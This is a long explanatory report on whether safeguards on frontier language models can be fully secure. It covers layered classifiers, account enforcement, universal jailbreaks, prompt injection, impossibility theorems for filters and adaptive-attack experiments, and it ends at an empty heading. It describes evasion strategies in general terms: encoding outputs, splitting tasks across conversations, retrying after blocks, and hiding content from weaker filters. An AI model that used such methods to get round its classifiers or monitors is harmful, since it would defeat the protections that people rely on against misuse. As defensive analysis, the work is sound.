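# Can the safeguards on a highly capable AI model be made fully secure, and why are jailbreaks still found after release?

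## What a safeguard is and what "fully secure" could mean

A large language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce its own, including answers, essays and working software. The most capable models can now find flaws in software, write code that exploits those flaws, and help with advanced laboratory biology. These skills are dual use, meaning that the same task can serve a legitimate or a harmful end, as when a company searches its own code for flaws to fix and a criminal searches the same code for a way to break in. Developers therefore add safeguards to their strongest models. A safeguard is any measure, in the model itself or in the system around it, that stops the model from giving seriously harmful help. A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to do what its safeguards should block.

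The leading developers do not claim to have ended jailbreaks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suspended one of its models in June 2026. When it restored access, it wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that full robustness is "probably impossible" for any AI model. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report released that July, that some wide-ranging jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model. It aims to place barriers along the whole chain of steps leading to severe harm. How far this falls short of "secure" depends on what the word means, which in turn depends on what the safeguards are.

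### One request, layer by layer

GPT-5.6 comes in three versions: Sol, the most capable, then Terra and Luna. OpenAI rates all three as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, one level below "Critical" on its scale. OpenAI hosts the models on machines it controls, and users reach them through ChatGPT or a programming interface, so every request and answer passes through a system that OpenAI can inspect. Suppose a user asks Sol to combine several software flaws into a working attack on somebody else's network.

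Sol itself may refuse a request. OpenAI gave it refusal training, which uses examples of harmful requests and of attempts to disguise them. When OpenAI tested this layer alone, Sol answered safely on 94.3% of held-out biology prompts of the severe kind, slightly below the 95.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.5, but it refused far fewer harmless biology questions. The layer was much weaker in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two months later, reports that Sol refused 59% of the time on the company's cyber jailbreak tests, against 91.5% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. Sol's training therefore failed about two times in five on those tests, and only safeguards outside the model could have stopped those attempts.

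A model generates text piece by piece, and at each step its network holds a pattern of numbers called its activations. A classifier is a separate automated system that judges whether material is harmful. Sol and Terra run with activation classifiers, which judge the activations before the words are complete. If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while another check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it resume. Activation patterns differ from model to model, so OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each one.

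A further scan covers the messages in every conversation, on all three models. It has two tiers, largely to reduce cost and delay. A fast classifier checks only whether the text concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model called a safety reasoner compares the text with a written list of threats and blocks whatever falls in the high-risk part. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes much the same design. A probe screens the activations of all traffic and passes anything related to cyberattacks to a second language model, and the two together determine whether to block it. When something is blocked, most of Anthropic's products give the user an answer from an older, weaker model instead of a refusal.

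OpenAI reports that its scanning caught 94.8% of the biology cases it should have caught and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases, a measure called recall. OpenAI chose hard and borderline cases for this test, so the figures do not describe ordinary traffic. The set of cases was also fixed, so the test cannot show how well the scanning works against someone who keeps adjusting an attack.

If the request gets past all of this, slower measures remain. OpenAI runs automated systems that look across conversations for unsafe patterns that no single exchange would reveal. An account that crosses a risk threshold can go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. OpenAI may then watch the account more closely, tighten its blocking, cut its access to the riskier capabilities, or ban it. Businesses that build products on the model can attach an identifier to each of their users, which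 lets OpenAI act against one person without shutting out the whole company. Starting with Astra, OpenAI also trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

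The last layer concerns who is asking. A professional tester may have a contract to attack the network in our example. OpenAI runs a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives individuals and organisations looser limits for defensive work once they verify their identity. A parallel programme for biology is open to vetted organisations. Neither programme switches off monitoring or permits the most dangerous help. The programmes let OpenAI set stricter limits for everyone else. They also make verified accounts a target for theft, which is presumably why members of the cyber programme must turn on stronger account security to keep their access to the most capable models.

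### Why several layers, and when they help

In this arrangement, which security engineers call defence in depth, several imperfect safeguards are placed so that an attacker must get past all of them. A trick that stops the model from refusing does not by itself get past a separate classifier. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic made this point in reply to a researcher who claimed to have broken Fable 5.

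The gain from layering safeguards depends on whether they fail on different requests. Two safeguards that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their misses are unrelated, but still one in ten if they miss the same attacks. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason. Its recall figures suggest that this separation is hard to achieve. In cybersecurity, the scan of prompts missed 25.1% of the test cases and the scan of answers missed 20.2%. If those misses were unrelated, only about 5% of cases would get past both, but the overall miss rate was 19.4%. If the overall figure counts a case as caught when either scan catches it, which is the natural reading, the prompt scan also missed nearly everything the answer scan missed. Some overlap is unsurprising because both scans belong to one monitoring system, and layers that differ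 more may do better. Multiplying the published failure rates together therefore doesn't give a reliable failure rate for the combined safeguards.

The length of an attack also helps the defender. OpenAI argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that if each one needs its own jailbreak, the effort required rises exponentially. This is right if a block forces the attacker to start over. Someone who gets through 95% of the time at each step will complete 100 steps in a row on fewer than one attempt in a hundred. But if they can retry from the last successful step after each block, the whole job takes about 105 tries, and the effort grows only in proportion to the length. Anthropic let an automated attacker restart and rewind this way over 400 turns in one internal test of Fable 5. The exponential argument therefore depends on account enforcement,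 since repeated blocks hurt an attacker only if they lead to action against the account. It also assumes that no single technique works at every step.

### Narrow jailbreaks, universal jailbreaks and prompt injection

A technique that works at every step, or nearly every step, is a universal jailbreak. It unblocks a wide range of harmful tasks, as if the safeguards were absent. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour or works only in limited circumstances. OpenAI calls a technique universal if it succeeds across many different prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in California, counts a jailbreak as universal when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. This threshold matters when comparing results, because a technique that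 succeeds on half of the requests in a field falls short of it but might still be a serious discovery.

Anthropic also distinguishes a minor kind of jailbreak. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer a request within that margin, so the user gets past the classifier but obtains only something Anthropic would not have minded providing.

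In all of these cases the user is the attacker. Prompt injection is a different problem, in which hostile text reaches the model through a document, a web page or a software tool. For example, a user might ask a model to sort the day's mail, and one message might contain a stranger's instructions to send the others elsewhere. The user is then the victim, so banning the account would punish the wrong person, and checking the user's identity would not reveal who wrote the message. Developers therefore measure the two problems separately. On OpenAI's tests of known injection attacks through search results and function calls, Sol scored 0.910, compared with 0.423 for GPT-5.1. Sol showed a far smaller gain against jailbreaks, where it performed about as well as GPT-5.5. The terms are not quite settled, since OpenAI also speaks of "direct" prompt injection when a user tries to override the operator's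 instructions to the model.

### Three meanings of "fully secure"

In the strictest sense, safeguards are fully secure if no input from anyone can get the model to do what they should block. One working jailbreak disproves such a claim, and only a proof could establish it, because there are far too many possible inputs to test. The definition also has to require that the model remain useful, since a model that refused every request would otherwise meet it. Anthropic and OpenAI are both using this strict sense when they say that some jailbreaks will probably always exist. Anthropic still described jailbreaking the cyber safeguards of Fable 5.1, in September 2026, as "extremely difficult, though not impossible". Even a minor jailbreak counts as a failure under this definition, which is one reason to use a less strict one.

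A weaker claim is that nobody can find a bypass within a stated budget of money, expert hours or computing time. Safes and locks carry ratings of this kind. Anthropic aimed for this kind of security when it launched Fable 5. It wanted to make any remaining universal jailbreak "sufficiently slow and costly" that it could detect and stop the jailbreak before anyone used it at scale. The evidence for such a claim is the cost to break, which is the money, time or computing a tester needed to find a working jailbreak. FAR.AI estimated it in dollars for four models in July 2026. Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into their building blocks, wrote a toolkit that recombines the blocks automatically, and ran several hundred thousand prompts. For $58, they could break Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in every field they tested. They found no universal jailbreak against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6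 Sol, and they estimated that finding one in this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

A claim that a model is secure against attackers with a given budget means little unless it specifies the kind of attacker. FAR.AI's headline prices assume an attacker who makes little effort and has the group's own toolkit. For some models, it found that real expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. GPT-5.6 Sol held out against that toolkit. However, OpenAI reports that in tests before the model's release, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round, often within hours. AISI's testers could see the safety reasoner's working, the exact wording of the policy and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in, none of which an outside attacker would see, and OpenAI worked to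 close the specific holes before launch. The two results do not contradict each other, because they involve different attackers and somewhat different versions of the system.

The most permissive meaning of "fully secure" is that no bypass leads to serious harm. Jailbreaks may exist, and people may find them easily, so long as what they obtain is of little use or a later barrier stops them. OpenAI aims for this with its chain of barriers. In biology, for instance, OpenAI worries less about a single answer that slips past one layer, because it supposes that someone trying to make a weapon would need repeated, tailored help and would run into refusals or a ban along the way. OpenAI calls this a hypothesis. Testing it requires evidence about how much a jailbroken model adds to what an attacker could already do, whether its help remains useful over a long task, and what investigators find in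 the record of real misuse. That record is skewed because it includes only the misuse that somebody detected.

Anthropic has drafted a scale that rates jailbreaks in this spirit, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It adds up four scores:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- breadth, or how many different tasks it works on;
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort separates the technique from a working attack;
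- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

A jailbreak with no capability gain rates 0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time would rate as serious, assuming no other tool could find it then, but one that led a model to find it today would rate 0 because every scanner now detects it.

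Judging by consequences is sensible but can give awkward results. In the example, the rating fell because the tools available to everyone had changed, while the model's behaviour stayed the same. Likewise, a developer's jailbreaks become less severe whenever a rival releases a capable model with weak safeguards, even though the world is no safer. FAR.AI concludes that, because attackers can switch to another model when one refuses them, security against serious harm depends a great deal on the weakest capable model within reach. Later sections cover the evidence on all three meanings, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Sol resisted a cheap automated search, but well-informed experts jailbroke it within hours, and neither result shows whether anyone could have used it to do serious damage.

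## What has been proved about the limits of safeguards

No developer has offered a proof that the safeguards on a general-purpose model are fully secure in the strictest sense, and since 2023 researchers have published several proofs of limits on what safeguards can do. Each proof assumes a simplified version of a model or filter, and most cover only one layer of protection. Some of the papers' titles greatly overstate what the theorems prove, so the assumptions matter as much as the conclusions.

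### Training that makes bad behaviour rare

Refusal training lowers the probability that a model will produce harmful text. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask what follows if that probability becomes tiny but never reaches zero. They picture the model P as a blend of two sources of text, one that behaves badly (P₋) and one that behaves well (P₊):

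P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The number α is the weight of the bad source before anyone types a prompt, and good training makes it very small. The theorem requires α to be above zero. It also requires the bad source to stay bad whatever prompt it receives, so that its sentences score on average no better than some negative number γ, on a scale from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). Finally, the two sources must remain distinguishable. Roughly, each new sentence from the bad source must be at least e^β times as likely under that source as under the good one, for some fixed β above zero. Given all this, for any small number ε there is a prompt that pulls the model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences need be no more than

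(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

The proof uses Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability given new evidence. A model continues the text it is given, so a prompt is evidence about which source the text comes from. Each sentence typical of the bad source multiplies the odds of that source by about e^β. If α is one in a million and β is 5, three such sentences make the bad source more likely than the other. Training that made the behaviour a thousand times rarer would add fewer than two sentences to the length in the formula.

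Under the same assumptions, some common defences only increase the amount of text an attacker needs. If the developer generates n answers and keeps the best-behaved one, the attacker needs only (log n)/β more sentences. A fixed preamble with instructions to behave well increases the required length in proportion to the preamble's length. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for the good source, so the attacker needs more text in total.

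To test the theory, Wolf and colleagues used Llama 2 13B chat, a model whose weights Meta had published. They trained a copy to be disagreeable and fed the copy's sentences to the original. The original became disagreeable too after roughly three sentences, about as many as their estimates of α and β implied. They also found that β was five times smaller in the model before its safety training. From this they conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out.

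The experiment measured the attitude expressed in the model's next sentence. Getting a model to sound disagreeable is much easier than getting correct, sustained help with a cyberattack, and the theorem does not link the two. An ordinary attacker also lacks the bad source to copy from, and the researchers had to build a stand-in for it. The theorem does not cover any classifier around the model, and it does not apply if α is exactly zero, which is what developers aim for when they remove dangerous knowledge from the training data.

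Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion through geometry. They split a prompt into a concept, which is what the user wants to know, and a query, which is how the user asks. They assume that the concept alone fixes which answers are possible, that safety training leaves the harmful ones possible but unlikely, and that an attacker can shift the model's probabilities by a distance of up to ε by rewording the query. With n possible answers, each set of probabilities is a point in a space of n − 1 dimensions. A jailbreak means reaching the part of the space where harmful answers have a combined probability of at least p. They set p very low, because an attacker who asks about 1/p times can expect one harmful answer. The attacker then succeeds with a probability of at least

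1 − γₛ × (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1))).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a rises with the number of harmful answers. The quantity γₛ (unrelated to the γ above) measures how densely training concentrates models in the region from which the attacker cannot reach the harmful part, compared with an even spread over the whole space. The proof uses the fact that in a space of very many dimensions, nearly all the volume lies close to the harmful part, so a small push from almost anywhere is enough to reach it.

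Safety training, however, is meant to keep a model from being "almost anywhere". Suppose there are 10,001 possible answers, ε is 0.03 and a is zero. If γₛ is 100, the formula guarantees the attacker a success rate of at least 86%. Once γₛ passes about 740, the formula guarantees nothing. γₛ can easily exceed that in 10,000 dimensions, where halving a spread's width in every direction makes it 2^10,000 times as dense. The theorem therefore shows that loosely aimed training fails, but it leaves open what well-aimed training can do. It also assumes that the attacker can shift the model by ε, which is what a developer would most like to measure.

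Su and colleagues also propose a fix. Standard training penalises a model for drifting from its earlier version, which can still produce harmful answers to harmful requests. They changed the point of comparison for those requests only. Across eleven ways of asking, from plain requests to automated attacks, the average success rate fell from 42% to 37% on one standard test and from 28% to 21% on another. A score for helpfulness fell from 6.8 to 6.6.

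### Filters that have to judge meaning

A classifier outside the model faces another obstacle, because it has to decide what a text means or what a program will do. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial question about what a program computes. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) uses the theorem to show that if a policy forbids programs that behave maliciously, no filter can sort every program correctly.

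Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, turn this into an exact condition. Let B be the set of forbidden outputs, and suppose that the model can produce any finite string of characters. A perfect guard F would block an output w exactly when w belongs to B:

F(w) = 1 if and only if w ∈ B.

Such a guard exists if and only if B is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always correctly determines whether a string belongs to B. A perfect guard would itself be that algorithm, and a programmer could turn a guard with only finitely many mistakes into a perfect one by listing the mistakes and correcting them. So if B is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes, and every guard that blocks all of B also blocks infinitely many harmless outputs.

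This theorem is the broadest in this section, because the guard can be anything a computer can run, including another language model or a whole stack of filters. It is also the least informative about a real service, where answers have a maximum length. That makes the set of possible answers finite, and a finite set is always decidable, even if only with an impossibly long list. Amer and colleagues also stress that their result sets no lower bound on the average error rate. A guard can make infinitely many mistakes among infinitely many strings and still be wrong so rarely that no user ever notices.

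To reach systems with limited answers, Glukhov and colleagues use a different argument, about disguise. They assume that a model can apply any reversible transformation to its answer when the user asks, such as putting it into a code. They also assume that a forbidden text stays forbidden in disguise if the recipient can undo the disguise. Let P now stand for the set of permitted outputs, out of all strings of up to n characters (Σⁿ). A filter that sees only the output, and does not know which codes the user knows, is then left with two consistent policies:

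P = ∅ or P = Σⁿ.

The filter must permit either everything or nothing. For any permitted text and any forbidden one, some code turns the forbidden text into the permitted one. The user may know that code, so the filter has to treat the permitted text as forbidden too.

This result depends largely on the definition of what is forbidden, which covers even a weather report because two people could have agreed that it stands for something else. The researchers acknowledge that in practice an attacker does not know the forbidden answer in advance and so cannot tailor a code that turns it into a weather report. They also say that this strict result does not apply to a filter that reads the prompt along with the answer, and that they did not consider filters that read a model's internal signals. OpenAI and Anthropic now use both kinds. Filters that read only the answer still have a real weakness,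 which grows as models get better at following complicated instructions.

The same researchers point out that a user can split a harmful task into harmless parts, request them in separate conversations, and combine them afterwards. Reading each part better does not solve this, because the filter never receives the plan for combining them. In the extreme case, a model limited to two possible answers could still release a forbidden text one bit at a time, provided that nothing blocked the requests. Usually, though, the attacker has to know how to divide the task and reassemble the parts, and someone with that knowledge may need the model less. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a computer security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users. The account-level review and identity checks that OpenAI now runs fit this approach, but an attacker could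 weaken them by spreading the parts over several accounts or several companies' models.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Developers want filters to use little compute, since they run on every message. *Jailbreak Paradox* (Rao, Choudhury and Aditya, 2024), a self-described work in progress, offers two theorems on whether a weak system can reliably monitor a strong one.

One paper claims that some models will always lack a highly accurate jailbreak classifier. The proof supposes that G is the most powerful model that can be jailbroken, where power includes good behaviour. If a perfect classifier for G existed, attaching it to G would produce a more powerful model, contradicting that assumption. The argument fails because a version of G with a perfect classifier could no longer be jailbroken, so it would not belong to the group in which G was supposed to be the most powerful. Even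 without that mistake, the contradiction might only show that no most powerful model exists, just as adding one to any number shows that there is no largest number.

Their other theorem is more plausible. If one model is at least as good as another at everything and better at something, the weaker model cannot detect every jailbreak of the stronger, because a jailbreak can rely on a skill the weaker model lacks. To illustrate this, the researchers translated three jailbreaks into Tamil and had three models judge the nine resulting answers. GPT-4o, the strongest, judged seven correctly, a version of Llama 2 trained on Tamil judged two, and plain Llama 2 judged none. Nine answers are a very small sample. The reasoning also has a gap, because a filter can block a message without understanding it. A filter that knew no Tamil could refuse everything in Tamil, which would be safe but would shut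 out every Tamil speaker.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, give a rigorous result about weak filters. They assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that take little time to make but that nobody can solve without a set amount of computing, even with many machines working at once. Cryptographers have proposed several constructions and generally expect them to hold. Take any source G of varied, innocent prompts. The theorem states that there is a second source G′, about as quick to run, and a model M′ that produces harmful output on prompts from G′, such that every filter F much faster than M′ satisfies

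Pr[F accepts a prompt from G′] ≈ Pr[F accepts a prompt from G].

The proof relies on the filter having less computing time than the model. The harmful content of a prompt can be hidden so that finding it takes more computation than the filter can do, but no more than the model can do. The filter then can't tell these prompts from innocent ones, and because a useful filter has to accept nearly all innocent prompts, it will accept nearly all of these harmful ones as well.

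For every source of innocent prompts, there is some model that fast filters cannot protect. The theorem does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 is such a model, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. They nonetheless conclude that filters without access to a model's internals cannot make it safe. The theorem supports only the narrower conclusion that no general recipe for building fast filters works for every possible model. Classifiers that read activations fall outside the theorem because they have access to the internals. OpenAI's two-tier scan of messages is closer to the case the theorem covers, because a prompt that looks innocent to the fast tier never reaches the careful one.

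Ball and colleagues prove a related result about filtering outputs. For any model, there is a second model whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's answers, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. Their proof constructs the standard of harm along with the second model. The result is therefore relevant mainly to cases where harm is very hard to recognise, and has little bearing on a request whose harmful answer any specialist would spot.

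Some filters rewrite suspicious prompts instead of blocking them. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, treat such a filter as a function D that turns each prompt x into another prompt. A score f(x) measures how harmful the model's response would be, and anything below a threshold τ counts as safe. They would like D to have three properties:

- continuity, so that similar prompts get similar rewrites;
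- preservation of utility, so that D(x) = x whenever f(x) < τ;
- completeness, so that f(D(x)) < τ for every x.

If the space of prompts forms one connected piece and contains both safe and unsafe prompts, no filter D can be continuous, leave every safe prompt unchanged, and bring every prompt's harm score below the threshold τ. A continuous filter that leaves every safe prompt unchanged must also leave prompts at the edge of the safe region unchanged. Those prompts score exactly τ, so the failure is slight. To show that clearly unsafe prompts also get through, Bhatt and colleagues must assume that harmfulness rises steeply near the edge, faster than the filter can reduce it.

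A computer program checked their proof, which rules out errors in the logic but does not show that the assumptions hold for real safeguards. For most deployed safeguards, they don't. The theorem assumes that a defence is continuous, but a classifier that blocks prompts jumps from "allowed" to "blocked". The researchers list such classifiers among the defences their theorem does not cover, along with safety training, output filters and human review.

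### Instructions and data in one stream

Another well-known argument is based on how language models are built. A model receives the operator's rules, the user's request and any document it has to read as a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. It computes each new token from the whole sequence, and no part of its architecture separates the instructions it should follow from text it should only read.

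Databases once had a similar weakness. In an attack called SQL injection, someone typed a command into a box meant for a name or an address, and a poorly written program pasted it into its own instructions to the database. Programmers can prevent this by sending the instruction and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as an instruction. Language models have no equivalent. Developers mark which text came from whom and train the model to give the operator's text more authority, but only this training enforces the distinction, and it sometimes fails. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that advises on such threats, made this comparison in December 2025 and warned that prompt injection may never be preventable in the way that SQL injection is. It urged designers to limit the damage a model can do if it follows an injected instruction.

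This argument applies to current designs, and a future design might separate the two kinds of text. The argument is also stronger for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. Perfect separation would solve the problem of a stranger hiding an instruction in an email, but when the user is the attacker, the harmful request arrives through the proper channel and the model still has to judge whether to grant it. Separation would at least protect the operator's rules from a user who tries to talk the model out of them. At present those rules are part of the same text sequence as the user's messages, which is why, in Wolf and colleagues' theory, a preamble can delay an attacker but not stop one.

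### From existence to difficulty

Most of these theorems show that a bypass exists, but not that anyone can find it. Similarly, every encrypted file has a key that opens it, but encryption is still useful because searching for the key would take too long. Wolf and colleagues come closest to estimating how hard a bypass is to find, since they put an upper limit on the length of the prompt needed. But even a short prompt can be hard to find. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10^280 possible prompts of 60 tokens, or about three sentences. Their experiment succeeded because they had a good source of candidate prompts and did not need to search.

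Cryptographers have specific mathematical reasons, tested over decades, to believe that encryption keys are hard to find, but nobody has a comparable argument for the safeguards on a language model. Theory therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the effort needed to break a safeguard, and the only way to learn how much is needed is to have people try.

The theorems also do not closely match real systems. The one that covers every possible guard assumes outputs of unlimited length and gives no error rate. Those that describe failure in more detail concern a model without filters, a filter with access to only part of the exchange, or a model built for the proof. None of them covers the full set of layers of safeguards around a model like Sol. Together, the theorems make it unreasonable to expect a perfect safeguard for a useful general-purpose model. They do not prove that one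 is impossible, so Anthropic's phrase "probably impossible" is about as strong as the evidence allows.

### What can be guaranteed, and at what cost

A rule can be enforced without error if it is simple enough to check. For example, a filter can block exactly the messages that contain a phrase from a list. Such a filter is easy to run but gives little protection, since a user can say the same thing in other words. At the other extreme, a developer could approve every permitted request and answer in advance. Glukhov and colleagues point out that the model would then work like a large lookup table, and that checking how all the approved answers might combine could take an unreasonable amount of work.

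Certified defences guarantee protection against limited changes to a prompt. Suppose a filter recognises a harmful request when it is stated plainly, but an attacker can fool the filter by adding up to 20 tokens at the end. The erase-and-check method removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20, and runs the filter on every version. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. One version must be the original plain request, so the attack fails whichever tokens the attacker adds.

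This requires 21 checks instead of one. It also raises the number of false positives, because a harmless prompt has 21 chances to trigger the filter. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the method would block 19% of harmless prompts, though in practice the versions resemble one another and the figure should be lower. The method becomes impractical if the attacker can scatter the extra tokens anywhere, since the filter would have to examine more than 10^27 versions of a 200-token prompt. The guarantee also covers only added text, so it doesn't apply when an attacker rephrases the request, translates it or splits it into parts. If the filter misses a request in its plain form, the guarantee gives no protection against that request.

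A stronger guarantee is possible for systems that act, by running programs or sending messages. Amer and colleagues distinguish a guard, which judges a text before anyone uses it, from a monitor, which watches each action as it happens and can stop it. They prove that a perfect monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which sequences of actions the policy forbids. Any policy that names specific harmful actions meets this condition. For example, a monitor can easily stop a program when it tries to delete a certain file, even though it may be impossible to predict whether the program will ever try. The monitor has to see every action and be able to block each one. The guarantee also covers only the actions the policy names, and harm can come from actions that nobody thought to include. Naming more actions gets in the way of more legitimate work.

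CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, applies a similar idea to prompt injection. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a small program to carry it out. Another model reads the untrusted emails or web pages and extracts the information the program needs, but cannot act. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks every action against a written policy. A hidden instruction in an email can therefore supply a false address or a misleading summary, but it cannot add a step to the program. The system completes fewer tasks than an unprotected one, especially when the right next step depends on what a document contains. Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies, and users may have to approve actions so often that they stop reading the requests.

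CaMeL is designed to treat the user as trusted, so it gives no protection when the user is the attacker. Monitors help against such a user only when the harm requires an action by the developer's own system. If someone asks for advice on growing a dangerous virus, the answer itself is the harm, and the later steps take place in a laboratory that the developer cannot see. A ban on such advice depends on the meaning or effect of a text. For policies of this kind, Amer and colleagues recommend that rule-makers set a tolerated error rate, for a specified pattern of use and a specified attacker, instead of demanding that a system never produce a forbidden output. They add that blocking more is not necessarily safer, because a strict filter may also withhold a harmless warning or remedy that somebody needs.

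## Laboratory tests of defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers often begin measuring a safeguard's strength by running a collection of published attacks against it and counting how many succeed. This method takes few resources, is easy to repeat, and works well for checking whether a developer has dealt with known problems. It is much less useful for judging whether the safeguard can withstand an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defence and adjusts as the defence responds.

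The two kinds of test can give very different results. Every attack in a published collection once worked against an earlier model, and developers have had time to train newer models on it or similar ones. A high score may therefore mean only that the model has learned to block those attacks. An average over a fixed list also doesn't reflect how attackers behave, because they stop using techniques that fail. A safeguard that blocks 99 of 100 known techniques scores 99%, but an attacker who tries them all will find the one that works and use it from then on.

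OpenAI's tests of prompt injection show how quickly a fixed set of attacks can stop being a useful test. One set targets connectors, which link a model to outside services such as a user's email. GPT-5.1 scored 0.649 on it, GPT-5.2 scored 0.971, and GPT-5.5 scored the maximum of 1.000. A second set covers search and function calling, in which the model uses outside software, and has stronger attacks in largely the same format. GPT-5.4 scored 0.998 on connectors but only 0.697 on this set, so its near-perfect score depended heavily on which attacks OpenAI chose. Sol's score of 0.910 came from this stronger set, on which the cheaper Terra scored 0.946. These attacks are also already known, so the scores may overstate how well the models would do against new ones.

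In August 2026, OpenAI added tests with an automated attacker called GPT-Red, a model that learns new attacks through repeated practice. This comes closer to a real opponent, but GPT-Red is limited to one message in its final attack, and OpenAI reports only the average success rate over all attempts. A low average can still leave a model exposed. If one attempt in a hundred works and nothing stops the attacker from trying again, the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts.

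### One forbidden word, one forbidden subject

In 2024, when models were much weaker than they are now, two groups of researchers made the defender's job as easy as they could. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) counted an answer as harmful exactly when it contained the word "purple". They reasoned that a safeguard can fail because its definition of harm is wrong or because it does not enforce that definition. Nobody can dispute the definition in this test, so every failure is a failure of enforcement.

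Researchers used ChatGPT to generate 3,552 questions that invite the word "purple", such as what colour red and blue make when mixed. They then trained three small models to answer without using the word. Before training, the models avoided it on 11% to 15% of the test questions. Afterwards, all three avoided it every time. The researchers then used a program to search for strings of text that, when added to a question, would make the models use the word again. With these strings added, the trained models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time.

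Kim and colleagues then trained the models on ten of the strings. The retrained models scored 100% against ten new strings that the program had found in the same way before the retraining. When the researchers ran the search again, against the retrained models, the scores fell to 8.7%, 0% and 7.7%. A developer who ran only the first test could have reported a complete success.

The training made the attacker work harder. For one model, the program originally needed 100 steps to find a working string of 20 tokens. After the first round of training it needed 500 steps and 100 tokens, and after the second, 2,300 steps and 300 tokens. Measured by the effort an attack takes, this is real progress. It was still far too little to stop anyone with a few computers, and the models' perfect scores on familiar attacks did not reveal that.

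Of three further defences, one screened the prompt, one rewrote it, and one added examples of refusals to it. Each scored 100% on ordinary questions when combined with the trained models, but attacks designed for that defence cut the scores to between 0% and 37.5%. The only reliable defence was also the simplest, a program that blocks any finished answer containing the word "purple".

Such a program works because the rule is exact. For real harms, someone has to write a definition that software can apply, and Kim and colleagues found that existing definitions were poor. When they filtered one model's answers to a harmless reading-comprehension test with a classifier from HarmBench, a standard collection of jailbreak tests, it blocked 64.3% of the answers.

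The experiment's attackers had full access to the internals of small models, which outsiders don't have with Sol or Claude. Larger models may also follow rules more reliably. The result is still a reason for caution about refusal training, because the models had learned to avoid the word on the kinds of prompt used in training but not on prompts that an attacker built to make them say it. A model that must refuse help with biological weapons has to apply its training to such attacks too, while also judging what each request means.

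*Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested defences against a single real danger, help with making a bomb. An answer counted as a failure only if it added accurate technical detail well beyond an encyclopaedia's description and a schoolchild could use the result to build a lethal device. People judged the answers, because a defender could use any automated judge as a filter and get a perfect score without being any safer.

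The researchers gathered 321 known jailbreaks on the subject. None worked against the Claude 3 models, GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o, and only two older versions of GPT-3.5 were vulnerable to any of them. The researchers then wrote a new question about one type of device. With small changes for each model, it drew dangerous answers from each of these commercial models in at least 20% of trials, and from GPT-4o in all ten. The researchers also gave three versions of GPT-3.5 extra training on 3,725 HarmBench attacks. These versions resisted all 321 known jailbreaks but still failed on the new question between 10% and 60% of the time.

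Classifiers did better on some attacks and worse on others. Wang and colleagues counted a classifier as broken if it could stop an attack only by also blocking more than 5% of harmless requests. By this measure, they broke all five existing classifiers they tested. The one built on GPT-4o, the most capable model of the five, caught the new question and every known jailbreak, but it could stop a prompt injection aimed at the classifier itself only by blocking every request.

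They also built their own classifier, which reads the request and the answer together and works through a checklist. Members of the public made more than 3,000 attempts to beat it while the researchers were still improving it, and six succeeded. It also missed one of the 321 known jailbreaks, one that the other classifiers had caught. A casual user would probably have given up, but the known jailbreak it missed worked consistently, so anyone who found it could have reused it. Even on one narrow subject, the best defence made successful attacks rare but did not eliminate them.

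### Twelve published defences

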